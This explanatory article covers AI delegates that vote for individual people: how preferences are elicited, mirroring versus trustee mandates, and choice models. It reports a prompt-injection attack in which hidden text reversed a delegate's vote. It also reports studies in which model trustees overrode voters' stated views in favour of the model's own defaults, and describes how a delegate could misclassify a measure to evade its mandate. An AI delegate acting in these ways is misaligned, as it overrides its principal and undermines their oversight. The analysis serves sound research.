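# Eliciting a person's governance preferences for an AI delegate, and checking that it acts on them

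## What an AI delegate does and what it needs to know

An AI delegate is a software agent that votes, ranks options or argues in a collective decision on behalf of one person. People who propose such agents usually start from the problem that voters lack time to study everything on the ballot. In November 2024, California's voters faced ten statewide propositions, along with many judges, school boards, water districts and local measures. The official voter guide, which included arguments, rebuttals and a fiscal analysis for each proposition, ran to 128 pages. The political scientist Andrew Hall describes that ballot in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, and writes that most voters he knows research the top of the ticket carefully, skim a few propositions, and then guess or leave the rest blank. Shareholders face a similar problem every year with the ballots that companies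 send out before their annual meetings.

The principal is the person the delegate acts for. Governance preferences are what the principal wants from collective decisions: their positions, their reasons, how much each issue matters to them and what trade-offs they would accept. Elicitation means finding these out by asking questions, having the principal compare options, interviewing them or looking at their past choices. The preference record stores the result for the delegate to use, and may be a page of text, a structured file or a statistical model.

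A delegate is faithful when its votes and arguments follow from the principal's preferences in the way the principal asked for. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes an investor who generally backs climate proposals but makes exceptions for the industry they work in. If the elicitation asks only about climate, it will miss the exception, and the delegate will vote against the investor's wishes whenever a climate proposal affects that industry. The error will be hard to notice because the delegate's votes will be consistent and well reasoned.

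### Why so few people vote

Reading a proposal takes effort and one vote rarely changes the result, so even people who care about the outcome have weak reasons to take part or inform themselves (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026, *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*).

Many small investors own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote the shares for them. Since 2021, large managers such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced pass-through voting, which gives investors a say in how the fund votes their portion. A small investor typically picks one policy from a short menu, which might include a standard governance policy, an environmental one or a faith-based one. Fulay and colleagues report that 2% of eligible retail investors opted in to Vanguard's pilot.

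By the third quarter of 2025, investors with more than 20% of BlackRock's eligible assets, over $800 billion, had chosen to vote directly, according to Malenko and Malenko (2023), in *Voting Choice*, a working paper revised in December 2025. This figure is much higher than Vanguard's, but it measures the share of assets rather than the share of people, and BlackRock's programme began with institutions. A pension fund with staff to handle voting can use a vote that an ordinary saver will ignore. Many shares go unvoted even in widely reported votes. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, reports that holders of about a quarter of Goldman Sachs's shares did not vote in 2025 when $80 million of retention bonuses for two executives drew record opposition.

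Turnout is lower still in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run a software project or a treasury through votes by the holders of a digital token. *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation* (Droll, Kaushik and Messias) cites earlier studies in which 1% of users voted frequently and holders exercised only 15% of the voting power. Many DAOs let holders lend their votes to a human delegate, but this helps less than one might hope. At House of Stake, the DAO of the NEAR blockchain, 425 addresses had locked up tokens in return for votes by March 2026, but only 139 had passed those votes to another address. House of Stake interprets this to mean that people who take the trouble to lock tokens want direct influence. If so, some of the people most interested in governance may not want a delegate of any kind.

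Higher turnout would not by itself improve decisions. Malenko and Malenko model a fund whose manager knows something about a proposal that the investors do not. Investors with moderate views leave their votes with the manager, while those with strong views take theirs back and vote on conviction, without the manager's information. Each investor considers only the effect on their own holdings, so investors can take back too many votes. In a version of the model where information is costly, having fewer votes also gives the manager less reason to study the proposals. Investors as a group can end up worse off than if the fund had cast every vote. The model does not include AI, but AI delegates that know their principals well and the proposals badly would bring the same uninformed convictions into the vote, in far greater numbers.

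### From augmented democracy to personal proxies

The idea of giving this work to software is older than the language models people now want to use for it. In the 1960s the psychologist Joseph Licklider suggested that people and computers working together would make some decisions better than either could alone. In 2018 César Hidalgo introduced "augmented democracy", in which software agents help citizens take part more often and in finer detail than elections allow.

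In the doctoral dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) notes that candidates and parties offer policies in bundles. A bundle spares citizens the work of judging each policy separately, but there may be no bundle that suits them. A software agent that knew a citizen's preferences could spare them the same work and still consider each policy on its own. Gudiño-Rosero calls such an agent a digital twin.

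One chapter, written with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo, tests the idea. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of proposals drawn at random from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on part of these choices and used them to predict the rest. The models tended to do better than a simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's, so they captured some preferences that party loyalty doesn't explain.

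Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that learns a citizen's views, advises on every ballot question and asks when it is unsure. In their most extreme version, millions of these proxies form a legislature that debates and votes. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal AI agents that would vote in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply from the developers of a rival voting system, describes a design in which AI agents can read but only people vote.

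### How a language model comes to speak for someone

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which also lets it answer questions. If someone asks it how to vote on a ballot measure, it will answer whether or not it knows anything about them. Developers have two main ways to make that answer reflect the preferences of the person it represents.

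The simpler one is prompting, in which a developer puts a description of the principal in the prompt, the text a model reads before it responds. Hall did this with Claude, Anthropic's model. They first worked out a written philosophy of corporate governance based on support for transparency and distrust of both concentrated power and proposals that substitute ideology for evidence. Hall then tested the delegate on a deliberately difficult case, a proposal by some Microsoft shareholders that the company publish a report on whether its AI products endanger human rights. The delegate recommended voting against it, for reasons that Hall recognised as Hall's own. (Hall later reversed the recommendation by hiding text in the proposal, an attack known as prompt injection.) The test covered only one proposal, and the person who built the delegate judged the result, so it shows that the method can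 work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

The other way is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on people's recorded answers, changing its numerical weights. The Brazilian experiment used this method. Fulay and colleagues expect fine-tuning to predict a person's votes more accurately in some cases, but they warn that it may narrow the model. A delegate fine-tuned only on environmental and social proposals may do badly on a merger. With prompting, all principals can share one model and only the description of each principal differs, so a principal who spots a mistake can correct a sentence in their description.

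Either kind of delegate can return a plain yes or no, or a probability that the principal would vote yes. The choice can change the result when a fund adds up the votes. In the scheme Fulay and colleagues propose, each investor *i* has a weight *v*ᵢ equal to their share of the fund's money, and the delegate estimates a probability *p*ᵢ that they support the proposal. The fund's total support is the sum of *v*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ over all investors. Suppose three investors hold 45%, 35% and 20% of a fund, and their delegates estimate probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Support is 0.405 + 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.625, or 62.5%, and the proposal passes by majority. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, only the first investor counts as a yes, support is 45%, and the proposal fails. Fulay and colleagues allow both procedures, so the fund would have to pick one before it saw any results.

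### What is running and what is only announced

People have proposed AI delegates for company votes, ballot measures, DAOs and public deliberations. A good deal of AI is already used in these settings, but very little of it acts for one identifiable person.

The best-known AI system for voting on company ballots is Proxy IQ, an in-house tool at J.P. Morgan's asset management arm. In January 2026 the asset manager told clients that it would use Proxy IQ for US companies instead of outside proxy advisers, which research company ballots and recommend votes. Hall wrote that the bank had "mass-deployed AI voting" for $7 trillion in assets. By Hall's account, two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, have over 90% of the market. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* describes a common charge, disputed by shareholder advocacy groups, that the two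 firms work to advance liberal causes.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's own *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a more modest role for AI. The firm voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings in 2025. AI helps it assess filings, collect data and summarise research for more than 3,000 US meetings. Stewardship specialists and investment professionals then decide the votes together, under the firm's published guidelines. Since 1 April 2026 the firm has used no adviser's research in the United States, except where a conflict of interest or a regulation requires it to hand a vote over. Banking Dive likewise reports that the tool will "help make voting decisions", and Net Zero Investor's *AI and proxy voting* reports that J.P. Morgan keeps responsibility for them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive* (2026) notes that Wells Fargo has also adopted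 an AI-enabled tool.

Proxy IQ helps one firm apply its own guidelines to the shares it manages. It does not start from what any single client wants, so it is not an AI delegate in the sense defined above. Fulay and colleagues propose a personal version for fund investors as a research programme.

For ballot measures, the uses are advisory. Schneier and Sanders mention websites that suggest votes after a few questions, and Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer estimate that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for political advice. Schneier and Sanders call letting an AI proxy cast the ballot far more speculative.

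Agents have gone further in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) than anywhere else. Some only assist people. *Exploring Web3 Governance Enhancement through AI* gives several examples, including a tool that the community of Aave, a lending protocol, uses to summarise long forum debates. Other agents vote. The developer Blockful reports in *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* that its agents have cast votes in ENS DAO, each following a "bias prompt" and giving its reasoning. For Arbitrum, a second DAO, Blockful planned five agents and wanted a million tokens' worth of voting power for each. Token holders would choose three of the biases in a contest, and Blockful would write the other two, on public goods funding and the DAO's long-term survival. Each agent would represent a cause, and token holders could back the one they like, much as voters back a party.

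NEAR planned something closer to a personal delegate. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* scheduled a proposal-screening dashboard for late 2025, a Delegate Agent for the first quarter of 2026 and an agent to manage membership for the second quarter. The first Delegate Agent would have voted on the dashboard's general evaluations, and a later upgrade would have given each user a copy to personalise with private memory. The roadmap's discussion thread mentions an early release of the dashboard but no release of the delegate. One reader commented there that it was too soon to give an agent much voting power. House of Stake described itself as "actively developing verifiable AI delegates" when it announced a research partnership with Stanford's OpenLab.

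House of Stake's emphasis has since shifted. Its plan for April to December 2026 concentrates on economic policy, pauses the official role for human delegates and doesn't mention AI delegates. NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* gives high priority to making tokens easier to lock and attracting more meaningful proposals. The DAO is still active. EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* (2026) reports a vote in November with 99.96% support. As far as the public record shows, the DAO's AI delegate is still only planned.

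**Deliberations.** A delegate in a deliberation would have to argue, and the work on this is experimental. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records and had agents from the same party deliberate, to see whether the resulting statements covered a wider range of the party's views than its official communications did. Another chapter uses data from a 2023 deliberative experiment in the United Kingdom to study how attackers could steer a discussion that a language model mediates. Both studies used records of what people had already said, and neither placed a person's agent in a live assembly.

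### The case for delegates and the worry about disengagement

Fulay and colleagues argue for AI delegates mainly on grounds of scale, since millions of investors will not study hundreds of proposals a year. Luigi Zingales and others have suggested an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors, which would deliberate properly but leave nearly everyone out. An AI delegate is cheap enough for every investor to have one, and it can keep track of the exception for the investor's own industry. Fulay and colleagues also call such representatives "incorruptible", which is hard to reconcile with Hall's report of getting one to reverse its position in about ten minutes.

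Schneier and Sanders see equality as the strongest reason to use AI proxies. Less affluent people often vote less, even in direct democracy, and equal access to a good proxy could narrow that gap. They add that a popular idea can fail because one phrase in a yes-or-no measure is slightly off, and its supporters may then wait years to try again. Citizens with proxies could answer more questions, more often, with more than two options.

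The same two writers put the objection as strongly as an opponent would. On a view they take from Aristotle, taking part in democracy is a form of self-realisation. People form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for a machine to read. Citizens who leave the arguing to their proxies therefore miss the process that would have given them a view to represent. If they start to believe the machine's account of what they think, they may also lose any conviction of their own. Hall similarly worries about tools that let voters opt out of thinking. Fulay and colleagues concede that over-reliance could, in time, leave people less able to understand governance decisions.

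Schneier and Sanders reply that nobody in a modern state can follow more than a small part of what government does, and that people have long left the rest to institutions. A proxy is another way of doing this, and a well-designed one would consult its owner as often as the owner liked. They do not want AI to pass all the laws while people forget how to make them.

How much people lose by using a delegate depends on what it replaces. The 98% of eligible investors who stayed out of Vanguard's pilot probably weren't studying company ballots, so they would lose little. A Californian who now studies the top of the ticket would lose more if the delegate took over that part too. Studies could settle some of this dispute, for instance by comparing how much people know and discuss with and without a delegate, but both sides are still arguing from principle.

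### The order of the work

Building a delegate starts with the mandate, the principal's instruction on what the delegate should be faithful to and how far it may decide alone. The principal has to say, for example, whether it should vote as they would vote now (the mirroring role) or as it judges best for them (the trustee role). The principal then answers questions about their preferences, and a preference record stores the answers. Before the delegate starts voting, or bargaining in some settings, someone should test it on decisions that the principal has already made and the delegate has not seen. Once the delegate is in use, the principal, or someone acting for them, has to supervise it by checking what it did, correcting the record when the principal's views change, and taking back the decisions it should not make alone.

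## Deciding what the delegate should be faithful to

A principal who tells a delegate to "vote the way I would want" has not yet said which vote that is. It could be the vote they would cast today, the vote they would cast after studying the proposal, or the vote that best serves their long-term interests. The mirroring role aims at today's vote, and the trustee role at the principal's long-term interests. The informed vote lies somewhere between the two, because it is still the principal's own choice but draws on knowledge they don't have yet. (Political theorists call the mirroring role the "delegate" model of representation, though an AI delegate can take either role.)

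### One proposal, different votes

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional voter, Margaret Anne Thompson, a staunch Republican with a business background who is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. The proposal is a government pension for everyone over 65. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict her vote, it predicted no, because she believes in self-reliance. When they asked it to score how good each result would be for her, out of 100, it gave the pension 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 for having no pension. A mirroring delegate would therefore vote no, and a trustee would vote yes.

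Margaret's informed vote depends on why she objects to the pension. Suppose she thinks it would replace people's private savings, but under the proposal it wouldn't. Reading the proposal would remove her objection, and she might well vote yes. If instead she thinks people ought to provide for their own old age, she could read all the published costings and still vote no. A delegate that voted yes for her benefit would then be overriding a considered conviction.

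On a yes-or-no question, at least two of these three targets always lead to the same vote. The principal often can't tell from a single vote which target the delegate was aiming at, so the target has to be stated in the mandate.

Deciding what the delegate should be faithful to also requires defining "informed". In their paper on shareholder voting, Fulay and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is how accurately a system carries out investors' existing preferences, from preference quality, which is whether investors would still hold those preferences after learning about the proposal and thinking it through. They add that an investor might decide differently after studying alone than after deliberating with other shareholders.

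### What political theory offers

Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) is the classic defence of the trustee role. Burke had just won a seat in Parliament, and a colleague had told the same voters that their instructions should bind their members. Burke replied that a representative should give the voters' wishes great weight and put their interests before his own, but "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He argued that legislation is a matter of reason, not inclination, so it makes no sense to fix the decision before the discussion or leave it to people who may be three hundred miles from the debate.

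The argument works only if there is a right answer about what serves people, whatever they want. Pitkin (1967) makes this point in *The Concept of Representation*, writing that for Burke, interest has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". Such an answer is plausible for a question such as which of two auditors is more competent, but much less plausible for Margaret's pension, where people disagree about what the state is for.

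Burke also told the voters that Parliament was "not a congress of ambassadors", each defending one interest against the others, and that a member should not promote a local interest that went against the good of the whole community. An assembly of AI delegates, each acting for one principal, is very close to a congress of ambassadors. A delegate that followed Burke strictly would sometimes vote against its own principal for everyone else's sake, which few principals would accept. Anyone who cites Burke in support of a personal trustee is adopting his trust in the representative's judgment but leaving out his view that this judgment should serve the whole community.

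Burke's point about distance is also weaker, since a delegate can send its principal a summary of the arguments before most votes. The point still holds for a live deliberation that the principal does not attend. Burke's voters could also vote him out. By 1780 he had angered them so much that he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from a patron. A principal has the same power over a delegate only if they can see how it voted.

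The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* uses James Madison to introduce the delegate model and quotes his warning that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." If representatives may judge badly, requiring them to follow the preferences of the people they represent gives some protection. Madison also saw a large and diverse population as a safeguard. That safeguard works less well for AI trustees, because millions of them might run on the same model and make the same mistake at once.

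*Federalist 63*, an essay of March 1788 that historians usually credit to Madison, argues the other side. It defends a senate because people gripped by passion, or misled by interested men, may call for measures they will later "lament and condemn". The senate's job is to hold out until they have thought again. This argument depends on the later opinion being the better one and on the representative being able to recognise a passing mood. Anyone who dislikes a vote can call it a passing mood. Still, the essay defers to the people's own later opinion, and a delegate can do the same by asking its principal again nearer the deadline instead of overruling them.

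One problem with the mirroring role is that the delegate would copy the principal's mistakes. Hanna Pitkin imagines representing a man called Jones at a financial conference because he is bad with figures. Jones himself would give up and probably decide wrongly, and it can hardly be her duty to do that for him. Ballots offer many similar cases. If a principal would misread a measure with a double negative and vote the wrong way, a perfect mirror would do the same. A test that counts how often the delegate matches the principal would score this as a success.

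Pitkin's own view, according to the summary of her article *Political Representation*, is that representing people means acting in their interest "in a manner responsive to their wishes". The representative neither acts as an independent expert nor simply follows instructions. Representatives who go against people's wishes owe them reasons, and people should judge them by those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she never adequately explains how to identify someone's objective interests. Language models are also hard to judge by their reasons in practice, because they can produce a fluent reason for almost any vote, and GPT-4o gave sensible-sounding reasons for both of Margaret's votes.

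Political theorists still debate how tightly constituents should bind their representatives, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Mandate vs Independence Controversy* (2025).

### The informed self

The best-known account of the informed self is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is about what a hypothetical superintelligence should do for humanity as a whole, and Fulay and colleagues later applied the idea to shareholder votes. In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A. His decision is box A, while his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him.

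Yudkowsky defines three ways in which a volition can be hard to work out:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is.
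- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself.

A delegate stays close to a principal's current views when it tells them that a measure repeals a tax they want to keep, but it moves further from those views when it tells them they would support the measure after studying public finance for two years.

Yudkowsky argues that someone helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at this and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". When spread and muddle get too high, he says, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer rather than guess. A delegate can similarly ask its principal.

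Harel and Malchai would allow a representative to go further. In *Vox Populi Vox Dei*, they argue that representing people means taking up their perspective and worldview, and that this often requires acting against their actual convictions. The argument works only if a person's worldview is definite enough to contradict a particular opinion, and many people's records won't be that consistent. If Margaret's record contained strong support for every other universal benefit, her no on pensions would look like an exception that needed explaining, and a delegate would have grounds to raise it.

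The informed vote also depends on the assumption that learning changes what people believe but not what they value. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* disputes this by comparing a hunter-gatherer, who wants a good hunt and to become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. A long education would change what the hunter wants, as well as helping him get what he wants now. Somebody must also choose the course of study, and a different course might produce a different vote.

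Some evidence from real deliberation makes this worry concrete. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting in the same direction. The support people voiced for a position during discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when they justified it well. A delegate therefore can't find its principal's informed vote by adding the average shift to the principal's current opinion. The informed vote depends on the person, and probably on which arguments they happen to hear.

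Language models have so far been poor at predicting such changes. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with a real panel that considered whether to resume a construction project. After the real panel's information stage, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.3%. When simulated panellists read summaries of the information, support fell in five of the six models, by as much as 28 percentage points. After simulated deliberation, all six models produced a majority for halting the project, even though all six answered correctly, when the researchers asked them directly, that the real panel had recommended resuming it.

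Simulated people can also be too stubborn. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that simulated advisers rarely gave up their first position, even after acknowledging the others' arguments. In one group of five, four leaned towards a safe policy and one towards a risky one, and all five kept their positions through several rounds. A delegate built this way could report that its principal's view had survived careful study, when it had survived because the model rarely changes its position.

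Both results concern simulated groups, and a delegate with a detailed record of one real person might do better. For now, the claim that "you would agree if you had studied this" is a guess. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking the investor to confirm the predicted choice. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a survey question on how important it is that an agent changes its mind only when the person it represents would.

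### What happens when a model judges long-term interest

Fulay and colleagues tested the trustee role more directly, in the study that Margaret comes from. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models then voted on each person's behalf on 15 topics: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, and their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. Ten topics were contested, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five (genetically modified food, vaccination, tariffs, fluoride in water and carbon emissions). Each topic had two proposals, the second worded to mean the opposite of the first.

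In the mirroring condition, the model read the biography and predicted the vote. In the trustee condition, the model only gave scores for how good a yes and a no would be for that person, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One formula, a standard one in economics, uses a score *u* for each of six five-year periods:

*U* = *u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + δ⁴*u*₄ + δ⁵*u*₅

The trustee works out *U* for a yes vote and for a no vote, and votes yes if the yes total is higher. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. When δ is 1, all thirty years count equally. When it is 0.5, the last five years count for about 3% as much as the first five.

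A simpler formula uses one short-term and one long-term score, with a weight *w* on the short term:

*U* = *w* × short-term score + (1 − *w*) × long-term score

(The paper writes both δ and *w* as α, although a high value favours the future in the first formula and the present in the second.)

The weight, which the designer chose, decides the vote of another fictional voter, Maria, a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. The proposal is universal healthcare. Claude scored a yes at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no at 75 and 50. Maria therefore votes no if only the short term counts and yes if only the long term counts, and the two options tie at 62.5 when *w* is one half. In Margaret's case, the pension wins at every possible weight. Her vote changed when the model based it on what would benefit her instead of what she believed.

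The researchers also asked each model for its own view, with no voter in the prompt. This view, the model default, tended to be liberal on contested issues. Trustee votes that gave most weight to the long term moved towards this default.

| Contested issues: share of votes matching the model default | Mirroring | Trustee, long-term weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
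| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Immigration is the most striking example. Averaged over the four models, support for increasing it was 59% in the mirroring condition and 92% in the trustee condition. When the wording was reversed, support for limiting or reducing immigration was about 30% in the mirroring condition and about 12% in the trustee condition.

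Republican and low-income profiles moved most. The narrowing of the gap between the parties seems more important than any single row. Republican and Democratic profiles were 73 points apart in how often they matched the default under mirroring, but 24 points apart under the trustee formulas. A vote among such trustees would hide much of the disagreement that the vote is meant to settle. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustees could give considerable power to the companies that supply the models.

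The movement looks more welcome on the expert-consensus topics. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Across these topics, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for low-income ones. But the models' defaults matched the expert view in 39 of 40 cases, so a shift towards the experts was almost always also a shift towards the default. Separating the two would require issues on which a model's default differs from the expert view.

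Some of these topics also mix questions of fact and value. A parent can accept that vaccines are safe and still object to schools requiring them. A trustee that votes for the requirement on this parent's behalf overrides their values without correcting any mistake.

The smaller models had a more basic problem. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini supported allowing genetically modified food for every profile, but also supported banning it for 97% of them. It did much the same with raising tariffs and keeping them low. Its row in the table deserves the least weight, because the researchers suspect that the model isn't capable enough to give reliable scores, and because its trustee votes on the consensus topics were on average further from the experts than its mirroring votes.

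The larger models gave steadier answers and also moved further, but four models are too few to show that drift grows with capability. All four are also well behind the models in use at the end of 2026, which may have different defaults or be better at keeping their own views out of a judgment about someone else's life.

The invented voters are a bigger limitation. One model wrote all the biographies, and a character it describes as a staunch Republican may vote more predictably than a real one. If so, the 19% figure partly reflects caricature, and the jump to 62% overstates what would happen with real people. Because Margaret is invented, no one can ask her whether the pension was good for her or whether she minds. The experiment is decent evidence that a model's own opinions affect how it judges someone's interests, but it can't show that the resulting votes serve anyone.

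### A sample mandate

The trustee role is therefore easiest to defend when the principal has no opinion to override, and the informed vote is easiest to defend when the principal can confirm it. The mandate below is for an imaginary principal, a hospital nurse who votes on ballot measures and owns shares through a fund that lets investors decide how their shares are voted.

> 1. Vote as I would vote today wherever my record shows my view, and on every question about rights, punishment, immigration, welfare or what companies should stand for. Do not ask whether the result is good for me.
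> 2. On technical matters where I have no view, such as approving an auditor or refinancing a water bond, use your judgment. Serve the interests I have listed in my record, and give each of the next twenty years equal weight. Send me your reasons in one sentence.
> 3. If a proposal could fall under rule 1 or rule 2, use rule 1.
> 4. If you think my view rests on a factual mistake, tell me the fact and its source before you vote. Change the vote only if I agree.
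> 5. Ask me first if a question falls under rule 1 and my record does not show my view or is contradictory, or if a proposal affects hospitals.
> 6. If I have not answered your question by the deadline, abstain. If an abstention would count as a vote against, do not cast my vote at all.

Under rule 1, Margaret's delegate would vote no on the pension. Under rule 4, if it found that she had misread the proposal, it would tell her and wait. Rule 2 gives the delegate a trustee's freedom, but the nurse has listed the interests and set the time horizon, so the delegate doesn't have to guess at either. Rule 5 applies only when a wrong guess would matter, because asking takes up the principal's time.

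Rule 6 has a close parallel among human agents. On 2 December 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that investment advisers need not vote every proxy their clients hold. Firms that run index funds and other passive strategies may stop voting, abstain or hand the decision on, as Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Clarifies Advisers' Options for Handling Client Proxy Votes* (2026), the adviser and client have to agree on the arrangement. (The guidance also permits "mirror voting", which means copying how other shareholders split their votes and is unrelated to the mirroring role.)

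The weak point of any mandate like this is that the delegate decides which rule applies to each measure. If a measure would require vaccination for public school, a delegate could treat it as a technical question about vaccine safety, apply rule 2, vote for the requirement, and appear to have followed its instructions. Rule 3 is meant to prevent this. Because the measure also raises the question of whether the state should compel parents, the delegate has to vote as the nurse would, and ask her if it can't tell from her record.

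## Asking the questions: surveys, comparisons and adaptive interviews

Under the nurse's mandate, her delegate must vote as she would wherever her record shows her view. That record is empty when she first sets the delegate up, and she may be willing to spend half an hour filling it. The questions have to cover her positions, how important each issue is to her, and her exceptions and trade-offs.

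Researchers have tried everything from tick-box surveys to two-hour interviews. The extra effort has so far bought less than one might expect.

### Fixed questionnaires

A fixed questionnaire contains the same questions for everyone. It is quick, and the principal can review and correct her answers afterwards. The best-known political version is the voting advice application, a website that compares a voter's positions with those of the parties and recommends the closest match. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is one of the most widely used.

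Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, give a typical matching formula. The score for party *j* is

match = −Σ *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|

where *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is the party's position, and *w*ᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. A perfect match scores 0, and disagreement pushes the score down.

Suppose a voter puts herself at 4 on taxes, with importance 2, and at 9 on immigration, with importance 5. Party P is at 4 on taxes and 6 on immigration, and party Q is at 8 and 9. If the website ignores importance, P is closer, with a total distance of 3 against Q's 4. If it multiplies each distance by the issue's importance, P's total is 15 and Q's is 8, so it recommends Q, though it would recommend P to a voter with the same positions who gave both issues equal importance.

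The designers of these websites choose the issues, so a voter whose main concern is missing cannot add it. The heaviest users are young, highly educated and already interested in politics, and probably need the least help. General-purpose language models reach far more people, and Atkinson and Saproza tested whether one could do the same job.

They used the answers of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only these answers and chose a party for each voter. The researchers compared its choices with those of the formula, using experts' ratings of where the parties stood.

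Gemini and the formula agreed for just under 70% of voters. For just over half of voters, Gemini's choice was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. People with little interest in politics or little formal education gained most.

However, Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, to 29% of the voters. The formula recommended it to about 20%, and about 15% had voted for it. Die Linke, on the far left, got under 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the formula's. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with another party on the right, so Gemini tended to pick the wrong party on the correct side of politics. When the researchers repeated the exercise, 85% of voters got the same advice, and each party's total hardly changed. Chance therefore doesn't explain the tilt towards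 the AfD, though it may explain why some voters' advice changed.

Atkinson and Saproza can only guess at the cause. Gemini may place the centre-right parties differently from the experts, or it may weight the issues differently from the formula. Three issues are also not much to base a choice of party on, and expert ratings are only one possible benchmark. But Gemini and the formula worked from the same answers, so a better questionnaire would not have closed the gap. Where a principal has given her positions and priorities as numbers, a formula is the safer way to combine them, because anyone can check the calculation.

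Questionnaires handle exceptions poorly, such as when a climate-minded investor exempts their own industry. Fulay and colleagues recommend adding open questions, so that investors can explain their reasons, and asking about any subject the fund expects to come up.

### Paired comparisons

A questionnaire also lets a voter ask for lower taxes and better services at the same time, whereas a paired comparison makes her choose between two options that differ in several ways. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. In one pair, patient A had three elderly dependents and had waited five years, while patient B had none, had waited one year and worked longer hours. Over many such pairs, a person's choices show how much each fact counts for them.

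A logistic choice model turns those choices into numbers. It describes each proposal *x* by its features and gives the principal a weight for each feature. The proposal's utility, meaning how much the principal likes it, is the weighted sum:

*u*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The probability that the principal prefers proposal *a* to proposal *b* depends on the difference in utility:

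P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)))

The probability is 50% when the utilities are equal and moves towards 0% or 100% as the gap between them grows. A computer fits the model by searching for the weights that make the principal's choices most probable.

Suppose an investor has a weight of 2 on "the company must publish a climate report" and −0.5 on each million dollars the report costs. Having no report has a utility of 0. A report costing $1 million has a utility of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the model gives an 82% chance that the investor supports it. At $4 million, the utility is 0 and the chance is 50%. The trade-off is the ratio of the two weights, 2 / 0.5, so the investor thinks a climate report is worth about $4 million of the company's money.

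The model can also represent an exception if the designer includes a feature for it. Suppose the designer adds a feature that equals 1 only when the proposal is about climate and the company is in the investor's own industry, and the fitted weight is −3. The $1 million report now has a utility of −1.5 in that industry, and the chance of support falls to 18%. Without that feature, the model averages the two kinds of case, so it understates the investor's support in other industries and overstates it in their own, and more comparisons won't fix this.

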